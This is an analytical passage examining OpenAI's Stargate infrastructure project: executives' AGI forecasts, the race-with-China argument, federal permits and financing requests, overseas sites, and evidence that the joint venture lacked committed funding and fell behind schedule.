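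Son's idea of AGI was much stricter than Altman's. An AI ten times as clever as people would easily pass the test in the Senate testimony and probably the one in the Charter. It would also come close to what most writers call superintelligence. Son reserved that word for AI 10,000 times as clever as people. In 2023 he expected this within 20 years, and in 2024 within ten. Although his forecasts give precise dates, nobody has explained how to measure whether one mind is ten times as clever as another, so nobody can check whether his standard has been met.

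Son may have lowered his standard for AGI between 2023 and 2024. In 2023 he defined it as ten times the sum of all human intelligence, and in 2024 as ten times as clever as humans, which is a far lower bar if it refers to an individual person. Business Today's explanation of AGI as "human-level reasoning" is lower still, but that is the newspaper's wording, not Son's. If Son still meant ten times human ability in February 2025, he was predicting a more capable AI than Altman was, and sooner, and AI that merely matched people would have had to arrive even earlier. In that case, he and Altman were not describing the same event when he told Trump that AGI was coming "very, very soon".

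### The case for being confident

The executives had better grounds for their claim than their loose definitions suggest. The strongest was the appearance of reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI launched the first of them, the o1 series, in 2024. Until then, developers had improved their models mainly by training them with more data and computing power, and by late 2024 there were reports that this method was giving smaller returns. Reasoning models offered a second way to improve, because they could also do better by using more computing power on each answer.

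Brown called o1 "a new scaling paradigm" and thought OpenAI was still at an early stage with it. If so, the company could expect much more progress from a method it already had. Branwen went further and theorised that reasoning models could produce the data needed to train their successors. His post fed the rumours that Altman tried to quash, but the mechanism he described does not require OpenAI to have built AGI already.

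In *Reflections*, the essay he posted as the Bloomberg interview came out, Altman wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". He expected the first AI agents to "join the workforce" during 2025 and said the company was starting to turn its attention to superintelligence. If OpenAI did know how to build AGI, it needed no further great discovery, only engineering and computing power, and four years looks like a reasonable allowance for those. The claim also fits with a plan to build data centres, though it does not establish how many AGI would need.

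Altman did not say how OpenAI knew this, and other parts of the essay are more tentative. He wrote that AI development had taken "many twists and turns" and that he expected more. Less than two weeks later, Brown reminded people that research problems remained unsolved. A developer can have good reason to think that a method will keep working and still be wrong about where it will stop working, and in January 2025 nobody had taken the new method far enough to find out.

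Altman was not alone in expecting AGI soon. Time noted that Elon Musk and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, both thought AI could outsmart people by 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who ran Microsoft's AI division, considered the uncertainty so high that all such declarations felt "ungrounded", partly because robotics was difficult. In the largest survey of AI researchers up to then, more than 2,700 of them collectively gave a 10% chance that AI could outperform people at most tasks by 2027. The survey's deadline is a year or two earlier than Altman's and its standard is closer to the Charter's, so the figure does not refute him, but it suggests that being "confident" was far from the usual view in the field.

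The testimony's comparison with 2016 was meant to show how much had changed, and it does show that OpenAI had narrowed its forecast. The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016) confirms that Brockman told senators general AI could be "ten to a hundred years away". Counted from that hearing on 30 November 2016, his range runs from late 2026 to 2116. Altman's deadline of January 2029 falls near the early end of that range, so OpenAI had cut the span from 90 years to less than four without reversing its forecast. Its nine years of building these systems gave it some justification for doing so.

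The comparison is flattering, however, because of the starting point Altman chose. Brockman's range was so wide that it amounted to saying he did not know, and almost any definite forecast would look like progress beside it. Measured against Altman's own early guess of 2025, the forecast had slipped by up to four years. Brockman was wary of such forecasts in 2016, and told the senators that it was more important to work on questions they could already answer. In his written *Statement of Greg Brockman*, he leaves out the range of dates and asks the government to collect its own data on AI, because "advanced AI has seemed just around the corner for decades".

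## The national-interest case and the race with China

Only Trump mentioned China at the White House, but OpenAI had raised competition with China with him seven months earlier, at the Las Vegas meeting in June 2024. To beat China, its executives asked for government investment in AI infrastructure and for Washington to set aside local regulations and environmental reviews. To Vima reports that a couple of days later Trump told the podcaster Logan Paul that the United States had to "take the lead over China" in AI, and complained that environmental rules were holding the country back. By the Republican convention in July, he had added an AI building programme to his platform.

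OpenAI needed the national-interest argument because a forecast that AGI is near is not, by itself, a reason for a government to act. If American companies were going to build AGI by 2029 anyway, the president could wait, but the prospect that China might build it first gave him a reason to help them.

### The case at its strongest

Altman made the argument in a Washington Post op-ed on 25 July 2024. Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’ will defeat*, quotes him describing two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies spread the benefits of AI. In the other, authoritarian governments use it to "cement and expand their power". "There is no third option," Altman wrote. He said that the United States was ahead but might not keep its lead, and noted that China planned to lead the world in AI by 2030. He warned that if authoritarian governments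 took the lead, they could force companies to hand over their users' data and could develop new cyberweapons.

Altman proposed an American-led coalition with tight security, rules on exports and foreign investment, shared norms, and "significantly larger quantities" of data centres and power plants. He told Axios that Washington was not yet taking the matter seriously enough (*Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024).

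None of the dangers Altman listed requires AGI, since a government can do a lot of harm with much weaker AI. OpenAI connected AGI to the race with China in March 2025, when it answered a White House request for ideas for a national AI plan. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, wrote that American industry was approaching AGI while the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Altman expected AGI by January 2029. Together, the two dates implied that the race would be decided during Trump's term.

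OpenAI never wrote out the whole argument, but its strongest version is roughly this. AGI could do the work of many skilled people at once, in weapons design, scientific research and business. How much of this work a country can get done depends on how much compute it has, so the country with the most compute when AGI arrives will gain the most, and can use some of that labour to build still better AI and stay ahead. It will also set the rules, because a government can inspect, regulate or even commandeer a data centre on its own soil but can do very little about one in another country. Power plants and data centres take years to build, so a country that waits for AGI before starting will be too late.

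The case for Stargate as insurance is stronger than the forecast behind it, because a government can accept that case without sharing Altman's confidence. If coming second to China would be bad enough, even a one-in-five chance of AGI by 2029 might justify preparing for it, much as countries pay for armies they hope not to use.

The national-interest case depends on a lead in compute producing a lasting lead in ability. Lehane said, and Altman repeated to the Senate, that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources" used to train and run it. Under this formula, intelligence rises by the same amount each time the resources double, so a country with twice its rival's compute has the same lead whether it has two gigawatts to its rival's one or twenty to its rival's ten.

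Lehane justified spending $500 billion for a one-step lead by saying that the value of each further step is "super-exponential", meaning that every doubling of resources multiplies the value by more than the previous doubling did. If this is right, a one-step lead becomes worth more and more as AI improves. He presented this as OpenAI's belief and gave no evidence for it.

Another of Lehane's principles points the other way. He wrote that the cost of using AI of a given ability falls about tenfold every 12 months. A rival that built or copied this year's best American model could then run it next year for about a tenth of the price. Being first is worth a fortune only if a short head start secures a permanent advantage, perhaps because AGI speeds up work on its successors. Lehane's observation that models were taking less and less time to improve lends this some support, but faster progress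 would help a rival too.

The argument also assumes that China is racing towards AGI, but the goal OpenAI cites is for China to lead in AI by 2030, not specifically to build AGI.

### The money that might have gone to China

OpenAI also made a financial version of the argument. On 13 January 2025, eight days before the Stargate announcement, it published a set of policy proposals, *AI in America* (2025). It estimated that global funds had $175 billion waiting to be invested in AI projects, and that if the United States did not attract this money, it would "flow to China-backed projects". OpenAI (2024) had used the same figure in a blueprint the previous November, adding that the only question was where the funds would go. By March 2025, Lehane was writing of "hundreds of billions of dollars", without explaining the increase.

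Trump said that the money for Stargate and other pledges would normally have gone to China. His claim is bolder than OpenAI's similar one because it concerned deals that investors had already made, while OpenAI was referring to money that nobody had committed yet.

The idea is partly plausible, since large investors do choose between countries, and a fund that cannot find a site with enough power in Texas may well invest elsewhere. But it could choose Europe, the Gulf or another industry, and OpenAI did not name a single fund that was choosing between an American project and a Chinese one. Stargate's own backers are poor examples, given Son's December pledge and MGX's stakes in other American AI companies. The $175 billion would also pay for only about a third of Stargate.

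### Permits, power and land

In his March submission, Lehane cited the race with China to support a long list of requests. He asked for faster permits, a national programme of power lines, more use of AI by federal agencies, and relief from state AI laws, of which legislators had proposed 781 that year. He also wanted to protect the right to train models on copyrighted works, and wrote that if Chinese developers had free access to such data and American ones did not, "the race for AI is effectively over". Several of these measures would have saved OpenAI money or trouble whatever China did. The race may be real, but an argument used to support every request is little help in deciding which ones the country needs.

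OpenAI had been preparing to make such requests. Lazzaro (2025) reports in *Race to build more AI infrastructure dominates tech* that OpenAI spent $1.75 million on lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before, and had tripled its lobbying team to 12 people.

On his first day in office, Trump declared an energy emergency and signed an order to speed up permits for energy projects. To Vima describes the order as the kind of policy OpenAI had been lobbying for. Other companies wanted it too. At the Stargate event, Trump explained the emergency with his slogan "drill, baby, drill".

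Trump inherited a land policy from Biden. *Executive Order 14141* (Biden, 2025) told the Defense and Energy departments to look for at least three sites each that private companies could lease for AI data centres, with the aim of having the centres running by the end of 2027. Biden gave much the same reason as OpenAI, that the country had to build in time to stay ahead of competitors who were already "racing to take the lead". But he evidently did not think the race with China meant that taxpayers should help to fund the infrastructure. He required the companies to pay for it, including new power plants, and to match their demand with new clean electricity.

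Trump told reporters in January 2025 that he would keep Biden's order, but on 23 July he revoked and replaced it. *Executive Order 14318* (Trump, 2025) still offered federal land, including sites on military bases, but dropped the clean-power rule and fast-tracked gas, coal and nuclear equipment along with the data centres. A data centre qualifies if it adds more than 100 MW of demand for AI or if its sponsor has committed at least $500 million. The first two buildings at Abilene, at 206 MW, would have met the first criterion.

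The July order also reversed Biden's position on federal funding. Trump directed the Commerce Department to start a financial support programme, which could include loans, loan guarantees, grants, tax incentives and offtake agreements (promises to buy a project's output in advance). If federal money covers less than half of a project's cost, agencies are to presume they do not control the project, which can exempt it from federal environmental review.

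Lehane had asked for guarantees, offtake agreements, tax credits and loans in March, so the president's July order put OpenAI's main financial requests on the government's agenda. The order depends on Congress to provide the money and makes no specific commitment to Stargate. Nobody can say how much OpenAI influenced it. Trump signed it alongside the national AI plan for which Lehane had written his submission, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the plan adopted many of the recommendations from more than 10,000 respondents.

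### Tax credits and the backstop dispute

In a letter of 27 October 2025 to Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, OpenAI's Lehane (2025) shifted the argument about China from money to electricity. Lehane wrote that China had added 429 GW of generating capacity in 2024 and the United States only 51 GW. He called the difference an "electron gap" and proposed a national target of 100 GW a year. The comparison points to a real difficulty for Stargate, whose planned 10 GW is about a fifth of the capacity the United States added in 2024.

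Lehane also asked the government to extend Congress's tax credit for chip factories to AI servers and AI data centres. Warren (2026), a Democratic senator who wrote to Altman about the request, gives the rate as 35%. If all of Stargate's $500 billion had qualified, the credit would have been worth $175 billion, though Congress would have had to decide how much of the spending qualified. Lehane also wanted grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of products such as transformers and specialised steel.

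Nine days later, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told The Wall Street Journal in an interview that the federal government could provide "the backstop, the guarantee" that would allow companies to finance chips for data centres. When the interviewer asked whether she meant a federal backstop for chip investment, she replied, "Exactly." Lenders would charge less with such a guarantee because taxpayers would bear the risk.

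Friar retracted the remark that night in a LinkedIn post, which TheBlaze quotes. She wrote that OpenAI "is not seeking a government backstop" and that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point". Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025) reports that Altman posted his own response the next day. "We do not have or want government guarantees for OpenAI data centers," he wrote, adding that taxpayers should not rescue companies that make bad decisions. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He said that the country had at least five companies building the most advanced models and that if one failed, others would take its place.

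Altman's denial agrees with the October letter, in which Lehane requested loan guarantees for manufacturers and only a tax credit for data centres. It is harder to reconcile with what OpenAI had written earlier. OpenAI had been recommending a federal backstop for ten months when Friar used the word. Its January blueprint proposed "Federal backstops for high-value AI public works" because private markets might not be able to pay for all the infrastructure AI needed. In March, Lehane supported government guarantees to help capital flow into AI infrastructure.

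OpenAI could reply that supporting an industry is different from guaranteeing one company's debts. Warren objects that the difference would matter little in practice. Altman had refused help for OpenAI but not for AI companies in general, and OpenAI would gain a great deal from a general scheme because of its enormous commitments.

Warren sometimes read OpenAI's requests broadly. In a November letter to Sacks and Kratsios, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025), she wrote that the company wanted loan guarantees under the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct industry for national defence. She wrote that these guarantees could prop up its data centres. Lehane had suggested using the act to support makers of materials and grid equipment, which would help data centres only indirectly. But Warren had also asked whether officials had discussed a backstop with OpenAI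 or drawn up plans for one, and Sacks had not replied by late January 2026.

Sacks shared the premise that America must win, but his post is awkward for the national-interest case. If other companies can replace any one that fails, the country needs a strong AI industry but does not need OpenAI or Stargate in particular. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won’t need a government bailout*, defended the company on similar lines, arguing that technology has no equivalent of a bank that is too big to fail. A half-finished data centre is harder to replace than a company, but if its tenant went bankrupt, the building in Texas would remain and a competitor could rent it.

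### One company's computers and foreign money

Stargate's backers presented it as a national asset, yet they were building it for a single customer. *Ideas to Power Democratic AI*, an OpenAI policy paper from June 2025, repeats both descriptions one paragraph apart.

Private companies can serve a national purpose, as arms manufacturers do under contracts that oblige them to deliver something to the government. OpenAI won a Pentagon contract that same month, worth $200 million according to To Vima, or 0.04% of Stargate's planned cost. Its June paper proposed an "American AI Leadership Reserve", modelled on the national oil reserve, under which the government would sign contracts for long-term access to compute. This suggests that the government had no general claim on Stargate's computers. OpenAI pointed out that the contracts would also reassure foreign investors, and having a customer that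 cannot go bankrupt makes it easier to borrow money for a data centre.

The best answer to the objection is that a data centre's location matters more than its tenant. Congress can pass laws that bind a data centre in Texas, and in an emergency the president has powers over it that he would not have over one in Shanghai. This is true whether the tenant is OpenAI or Google. But this argument supports American data centres in general, so it gives the government no reason to favour Stargate.

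The same answer addresses most of the worry about foreign money. SoftBank is Japanese and MGX belongs to Abu Dhabi, but OpenAI's blueprint had recommended bringing foreign capital to American sites, and an investor who owns part of a data centre in Texas cannot move it abroad. Japan is also a close ally. Abu Dhabi is a harder case because Biden's limits on chip exports, which had held up Altman's plans in the Gulf, covered countries where rivals such as China might get the chips. A share in the profits does not give MGX the chips or the models, but it could bring information or influence, depending on the rights attached to the shares.

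### Stargate sites outside the United States

In May 2025, less than four months after Altman said he was glad to build in America, OpenAI began offering to help build data centres in other countries. Altman told the Senate that governments around the world had asked for help with AI infrastructure. Under its OpenAI for Countries programme, the company would help these governments build data centres, and in exchange they would invest in Stargate. They would also get a version of ChatGPT adapted for their citizens. OpenAI said it would coordinate the programme with the American government.

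The first project was in Abu Dhabi. To Vima describes plans for a 5 GW campus built with the local company G42. OpenAI would take the first gigawatt, and other technology companies, probably including Musk's xAI, would take the rest. Sheikh Tahnoon, who oversees MGX, also controls G42. Altman was due to announce the deal beside Trump during the president's Gulf tour. Musk heard of it and complained so persistently to Trump's aides and G42 that they delayed the announcement by a week and agreed that no American official would attend.

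OpenAI's first gigawatt at the campus would be nearly five times the capacity of the first two buildings at Abilene, and the campus's full five gigawatts would equal half the capacity the partners planned for the United States. According to To Vima, the deal was possible only because the Trump administration had decided to roll back Biden's limits on chip exports.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AGI must be built in America. It also fits badly with Altman's two futures, because he had written that there was no third option, and the United Arab Emirates is a federation of hereditary monarchies.

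OpenAI replies that other countries will buy AI from somebody, and that it is better if they buy it from the United States than from China. Lehane called this "winning diffusion" in his March submission. He proposed security conditions for data centres in trusted countries, including a ban on Chinese equipment and protection against theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. On these terms, a data centre in the Gulf extends American influence and keeps out Huawei, the Chinese technology company.

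That may well be a sensible export policy, but it rests on a different idea of what gives a country control. If control comes from supplying the chips and models, Stargate does not have to be in Texas. But if the machines need to be on American soil, the campus in Abu Dhabi gives a foreign government power over a large share of the most advanced computers. Training models in the United States and only running them abroad could reconcile the two ideas, but the companies planned to train models in Abu Dhabi as well as run them there.

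A more practical defence is that the Gulf has money and electricity to spare, while the United States is short of power. This implies that building quickly matters more than building in America.

### Accepting that AGI is near and rejecting the race

Some people agree with Altman that AGI is close and think this is a reason not to race. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, argued that if one country were about to build superintelligence, its rivals would have good reason to stop it. They could expect either to be dominated by that country or, if the system's makers lost control, to suffer along with everyone else. The rivals would start with spying and cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the country's data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt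 and Wang called this form of deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

If they are right, an open American bid to reach superintelligence first would make the country less safe, and a few very large data centres would be easy targets. They wanted the United States to stop trying to win a monopoly, but to remain competitive, make more of its own chips and keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. They did not conclude that it should stop building.

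Their argument is about superintelligence, so it applies fully only if AGI would quickly lead there, as Son expected. Deterrence also requires each side to know roughly how far the other has progressed. Satellite images can show a data centre but not a better training method, and a government that misjudged its rival's progress might attack too early or not at all.

By 2026 many people inside the industry had come to doubt the race for a different reason: AI was beginning to speed up its own development. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, and Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google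 DeepMind had supported the call.

Amodei gave details in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block dangerous training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposed a general pause. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competitors.

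Altman's support for a slowdown is a change of emphasis. In March 2025 OpenAI had asked Washington to shield AI developers from state laws on the safety of advanced models, arguing in part that such laws would help China. The two positions do not necessarily conflict. A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a competitor, so it can support a joint slowdown and still race until its rivals agree to one. But a slowdown agreed among American companies would not bind Chinese ones, which is why the signatories of the July letter wanted an international effort.

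Supporters of the race argument can reasonably reply that a country well ahead can wait 90 days and keep its lead, and that more compute may keep it ahead. On this view, Stargate would give the country time for caution. How much time depends on the size of the lead, which Lehane had described to the White House as "not wide" and narrowing. If the lead is only a few months, a wait of two or three months would use up much of it.

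Even so, the reply supports having more compute than China better than it supports Stargate's timetable. Altman and Son wanted $500 billion of construction by January 2029 because they believed AGI was coming and the work was urgent. If the companies building AGI think they should take longer over each step, the government still has a reason to want data centres in the United States, but it has less reason to skip environmental reviews or guarantee loans to get them a few months sooner.

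## The case that the joint venture did not have the money

Government help could speed up construction, but Trump had presented Stargate as a private investment, so the partners still had to find $500 billion. Within hours of the announcement, Elon Musk wrote on X, "They don't actually have the money," adding that SoftBank had "well under $10B secured" and that he had this "on good authority". He was disputing the fourth premise of the case for Stargate, that these partners could pay for the compute in time.

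### Musk's challenge and the replies

Altman replied the next day, "Wrong, as you surely know," and invited Musk to visit the first site. He added that what was great for the country was not always best for Musk's companies. SoftBank declined to comment officially on Musk's figure, according to Meyer.

Musk had reasons to want Stargate to fail. He owned xAI, a direct competitor of OpenAI, which he had co-founded and had been feuding with for years. He also did not name his source. But he was leading the Trump administration's cost-cutting drive at the time, so he was contradicting a president he had good reason to please.

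Altman's reply did not address the figure. Crusoe, Blue Owl and their lenders were paying for the buildings at the site he offered to show Musk. A visit would have shown Musk that somebody was building for OpenAI, but not that the joint venture had $100 billion.

Two other chief executives defended the project. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman has ‘changed his perspective’ on Trump*, reports that Satya Nadella of Microsoft told CNBC he was "good" for his $80 billion. That was Microsoft's own AI budget, not money for Stargate. Rene Haas of Arm called the financial backing "quite solid" on Bloomberg Television. Flaherty (2025), in *ARM boost in $100bn Stargate data centre project*, points out that SoftBank owns Arm, so Haas was vouching for his company's owner. *Arm Holdings stock surges following CEO comments on Stargate* (2025), an Investing.com report, says he also told CNBC that day that the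 partners were still finalising the financial details. Arm's shares rose 14%.

The Financial Times soon found a source who agreed with Musk. "They don't have the money committed," the source said, as quoted in Futurism's *Stargate Gate*, adding that the partners had not worked out the structure or the financing either. SiliconANGLE's *New details emerge about Project Stargate as Meta discloses $60B+ AI investment* (2025) summarises the newspaper as reporting that the project lacked a fully developed plan. The source was anonymous, but the claim is consistent with the partners' announcement, in which they were still finalising their agreements. In *OpenAI Stargate Joint Venture Demystified*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Knuhtsen and colleagues (2025) called the scepticism "deserved".

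Meyer recalled that Trump's big infrastructure promises in his first term had ended in disappointment. The best-known case is Foxconn, a Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, which announced at the White House in 2017 that it would build a $10 billion factory in Wisconsin with up to 13,000 jobs. In 2021 it cut the plan to $672 million and fewer than 1,500 jobs. Foxconn could have afforded the factory, so its example is a reason to doubt White House announcements more than SoftBank's finances.

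### How much equity the partners had lined up

The day after the announcement, Altman told some colleagues that OpenAI and SoftBank would each commit $19 billion to the venture, according to figures that The Information obtained. OpenAI would hold about 40%, which implied the same share for SoftBank. Business Recorder's *OpenAI, SoftBank each commit $19bn to Stargate AI data center* reports that neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions about this.

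Accounts of the same report differ on how much Oracle and MGX would contribute. Some give $7 billion each, but Data Center Dynamics gives $7 billion for the two combined. The ownership shares fit the lower figure better. If $19 billion buys 40%, the total equity is $47.5 billion, which leaves $9.5 billion for Oracle and MGX together.

Other newspapers gave lower figures for the two main partners. The Financial Times reported more than $15 billion each, according to Data Phoenix. In July 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported $18 billion each and found no concrete promises from Oracle or MGX, according to The Decoder.

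| Account | OpenAI and SoftBank | Oracle and MGX | Total | Share of $100 billion | Share of $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Information, higher reading | $19 billion each | $7 billion each | $52 billion | 52% | 10% |
| The Information, lower reading | $19 billion each | $7 billion combined | $45 billion | 45% | 9% |
| Wall Street Journal, July 2025 | $18 billion each | Nothing firm | $36 billion | 36% | 7% |
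| Financial Times, January 2025 | Over $15 billion each | No figure | Over $30 billion | Over 30% | Over 6% |

Even on the highest count, the partners had lined up only about half of the $100 billion that they had promised to begin deploying immediately, and about a tenth of the full $500 billion. They had always intended to borrow much of the rest. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that equity might make up about 10% of the funding, which matches the highest count. SoftBank (2025) told shareholders in its annual report that its contribution to each Stargate project "would be limited relative to the total project scale".

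Musk's test was therefore too strict, because a venture does not need all the money itself if lenders will supply the rest. At Abilene the owners put in about a third. At that ratio, $45 to $52 billion of equity would support roughly $135 to $155 billion of construction, enough for the first stage of Stargate. The full $500 billion would need about $167 billion of equity, or lenders who would accept much less protection. If owners put in only a tenth, lenders would lose money once a site's value fell by more than a tenth. It could fall that far because about three quarters of the spending goes on equipment that soon becomes outdated.

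It was also unclear whether the partners had the money for the equity itself. OpenAI had raised only about $20 billion in total, some of it as cloud computing credits, and was thought to be losing money. Data Center Dynamics concluded that OpenAI would probably have to sell shares or borrow to pay its part. SoftBank had about $30 billion in cash, and Siegler noted at the time that neither SoftBank nor MGX seemed to have enough on hand for a $100 billion commitment.

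### What SoftBank borrowed for

SoftBank did begin to borrow, but to buy shares in OpenAI, not to fund the joint venture. It made a first payment of $7.5 billion in April 2025 with a one-year bridge loan, a short-term loan that the borrower plans to replace with permanent funding. It expected the loan to come from the Japanese bank Mizuho and other lenders. A further $22.5 billion was due in December.

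When SoftBank's finance chief, Yoshimitsu Goto, discussed these plans with analysts on 7 August 2025, he said the company would first see how much it could borrow against assets it already owned (SoftBank, *FY25Q1 Global Conference Call Q&A*, 2025). He valued its equity holdings at $270 billion, of which just under 80% were listed shares. SoftBank could therefore raise far more than its cash balance, but nowhere near the $450 billion that Stargate would need to borrow if equity covered only a tenth of the cost.

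If OpenAI paid for its half of the leading stake with money from SoftBank, SoftBank was the original source of $38 billion of the equity, about three quarters or more of the total. OpenAI's ability to pay also depended on its planned reorganisation as a for-profit company. Goto confirmed that SoftBank would invest only $10 billion in the second round if OpenAI did not complete the reorganisation.

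SoftBank later raised the money. Outlook Business' *SoftBank Completes $41 Bn OpenAI Investment, Takes Roughly 11% Stake* reports that $30 billion came from SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 and $11 billion from co-investors. Musk's claim that SoftBank had less than $10 billion "secured" in January, even if true, was a poor guide to what it could raise.

Very little of SoftBank's money had reached Stargate by August 2025. An analyst on Goto's call had noticed an investment of ¥96.3 billion, about $650 million, in the accounts for April to June. Goto said most of it had gone to Stargate but would not give the exact amount. He described it as start-up funding and "a relatively small amount" for a project of that scale. The whole investment was less than 4% of the $19 billion SoftBank had reportedly committed.

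### Why lenders preferred Oracle as a tenant

Most of the $500 billion would have to come from lenders, and the joint venture's only planned tenant was OpenAI, which was making heavy losses. A lender therefore had to believe that OpenAI would still be paying rent 10 or 15 years later, and that it would by then be earning several times as much.

Lenders charge higher interest for that risk. Suppose a one-gigawatt site costs $50 billion, as the partners' later figures imply, and the owners borrow $45 billion of it over 15 years. The payments would be about $4.9 billion a year at 7% interest and $5.9 billion at 10%. Across ten gigawatts, a weaker tenant would cost the project about $10 billion more a year at these illustrative rates.

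OpenAI tried to develop its own data centre sites in 2025 but calculated that it would pay a large premium to borrow on its own. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, based on reporting by The Information, describes how OpenAI employees travelled around the country looking for sites that could each hold 800 MW to 1.2 GW and would have power in 2026 or 2027. Executives discussed turning Stargate into a separate company that would build data centres and lease them back to OpenAI. Some wanted to use Stargate only to raise money for chips and infrastructure. But a separate company would still have depended on OpenAI's rent, and lenders offered much better terms if Oracle signed the lease.

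The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes* goes further in its account of the same reporting and says that lenders were unwilling to back OpenAI's projects at all. Refusing to lend is different from lending at a high price, but the two may have had the same effect on a project financed mostly with debt.

Oracle was a safer tenant because it had an established business. In the year to May 2025 it had revenue of $57.4 billion, and its operations generated $20.8 billion in cash. But it spent slightly more than that, $21.2 billion, on equipment and other capital investment, so its capacity to help was limited. When Oracle signs a lease and rents the computers to OpenAI, it owes the landlord rent even if OpenAI stops paying, so Oracle's shareholders and lenders now bear part of the risk.

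Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, gave a more favourable explanation at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, saying that the company was deliberately working with partners to protect its balance sheet. This is compatible with the reports about lenders, because a company that finds borrowing expensive has good reason to rely on another company's credit.

### "Not formed yet"

Oracle co-founded the joint venture but had yet to sign a contract with it in March 2025. Ellison said that a deal was coming "fairly soon", Data Center Dynamics reported. On 11 June, almost five months after the White House event, an analyst asked Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, whether the company's growth forecasts included Stargate. She answered that Stargate was "still in formation" and, when he asked again, that it was "not formed yet", according to MarketBeat's *Oracle Q4 2025 Earnings Call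 Transcript* (2025).

Catz probably meant that the partners had not agreed on how the venture would work, since Stargate LLC already existed as a Delaware company. Ellison then told the analysts that if Stargate "turns out to be everything it is advertised", Oracle had understated the growth of its order book. In January he had stood beside Trump and said ten buildings were under way. Investors can sue over misleading statements, so executives choose their words carefully on calls with them, which makes the June remarks better evidence of the venture's condition than the January ones.

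In July, Brown and Jin (2025) reported in *SoftBank-OpenAI's $500-bn AI project struggles to take off*, for The Wall Street Journal, that the new company had not completed any deal for a data centre. OpenAI and SoftBank had cut their plan for the year to one small data centre, probably in Ohio. They disagreed about where to build, especially about how many sites should involve SB Energy, an energy developer that SoftBank backs. SoftBank stood to gain from using SB Energy's sites, while OpenAI wanted computers as soon as possible from anyone who could supply them.

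OpenAI and SoftBank also had different ideas of what Stargate was. SoftBank held the trademark, according to Bisnow's *OpenAI Closing Data Center Deals Without Stargate Partner SoftBank*, but OpenAI was using the name for data centres in Abilene and Denton, Texas, that SoftBank had no part in.

The two companies replied that they were moving "at hyperscale speed" and would build 10 GW together. Axios' *OpenAI's data center ambitions collide with reality* (2025) reports that OpenAI announced that same week that it would develop another 4.5 GW with Oracle and now expected to exceed the $500 billion commitment. Saleem's *The Half A Trillion Dollar Stargate AI Venture Is Now Falling Victim* calculated that OpenAI had by then signed about $100 billion of data centre deals on its own that year, as much as the partners had promised in January. This is a fair defence of OpenAI's search for computing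 power, but most of the $100 billion was payments OpenAI would owe suppliers in later years, while the partners' January promise was of money that their joint company would invest.

### SoftBank concedes a delay

At its results briefing on 7 August 2025, SoftBank admitted in public for the first time that Stargate was behind schedule, according to Bloomberg Law's *SoftBank Concedes Stargate Project With OpenAI Needs More Time* (2025). "We need to take our time to prepare a model case for Stargate," Goto said. He expected "concrete" negotiations over a first site to begin soon. TelecomLive's *SoftBank concedes Stargate Project with OpenAI needs more time*, a longer version of the same Bloomberg story, adds that the venture had not begun raising funds or building data centres. Goto's figure of ¥96.3 billion suggests that SoftBank had put in some start-up money, but the venture had evidently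 not begun to borrow on the scale it needed.

Goto told analysts that the project was delayed because choosing sites was taking a long time, many parties were involved, and OpenAI and SoftBank had to agree on which projects from their separate lists came first. He did not mention a shortage of money, but a finance chief would be unlikely to volunteer that.

Analysts also asked whether Oracle's 4.5 GW deal was part of Stargate. Goto told one of them that SoftBank, which had financial responsibility for the $500 billion project, considered such deals "distinct from Stargate". Later in the call he told another that "we have not yet resolved" whether deals without SoftBank counted.

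Less than seven weeks later, the partners widened the definition of Stargate. Their September statement counted the Oracle sites as part of the project and declared it ahead of schedule. Cyprus Mail (2025) reported that SoftBank had links to only two of the five new sites and that Oracle was the partner at the other three. Seetharaman and Wang noted for Reuters that Stargate had started as a plan for a new company, and that OpenAI's executives now counted data centre projects launched months before the January announcement as part of it. Under this definition Stargate had nearly 7 GW of planned capacity, but the joint venture was no closer to completing a data centre.

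The partners also said in September that they were on a clear path to securing the full 10 GW by the end of 2025. The Information later reported that OpenAI missed its target of securing that much through SoftBank and Oracle by then.

### No staff and an umbrella

OpenAI and SoftBank resolved their dispute over one site without using the joint venture. OpenAI had hoped to build the first data centre of its own in Milam County, Texas, but SoftBank wanted to develop and own the project. OpenAI's team flew to Japan several times in September and October 2025 to negotiate with Son. Under the compromise they announced on 9 January 2026, SB Energy would build and own the 1 GW campus, and OpenAI would lease it and control its design. OpenAI and SoftBank also each invested $500 million in SB Energy.

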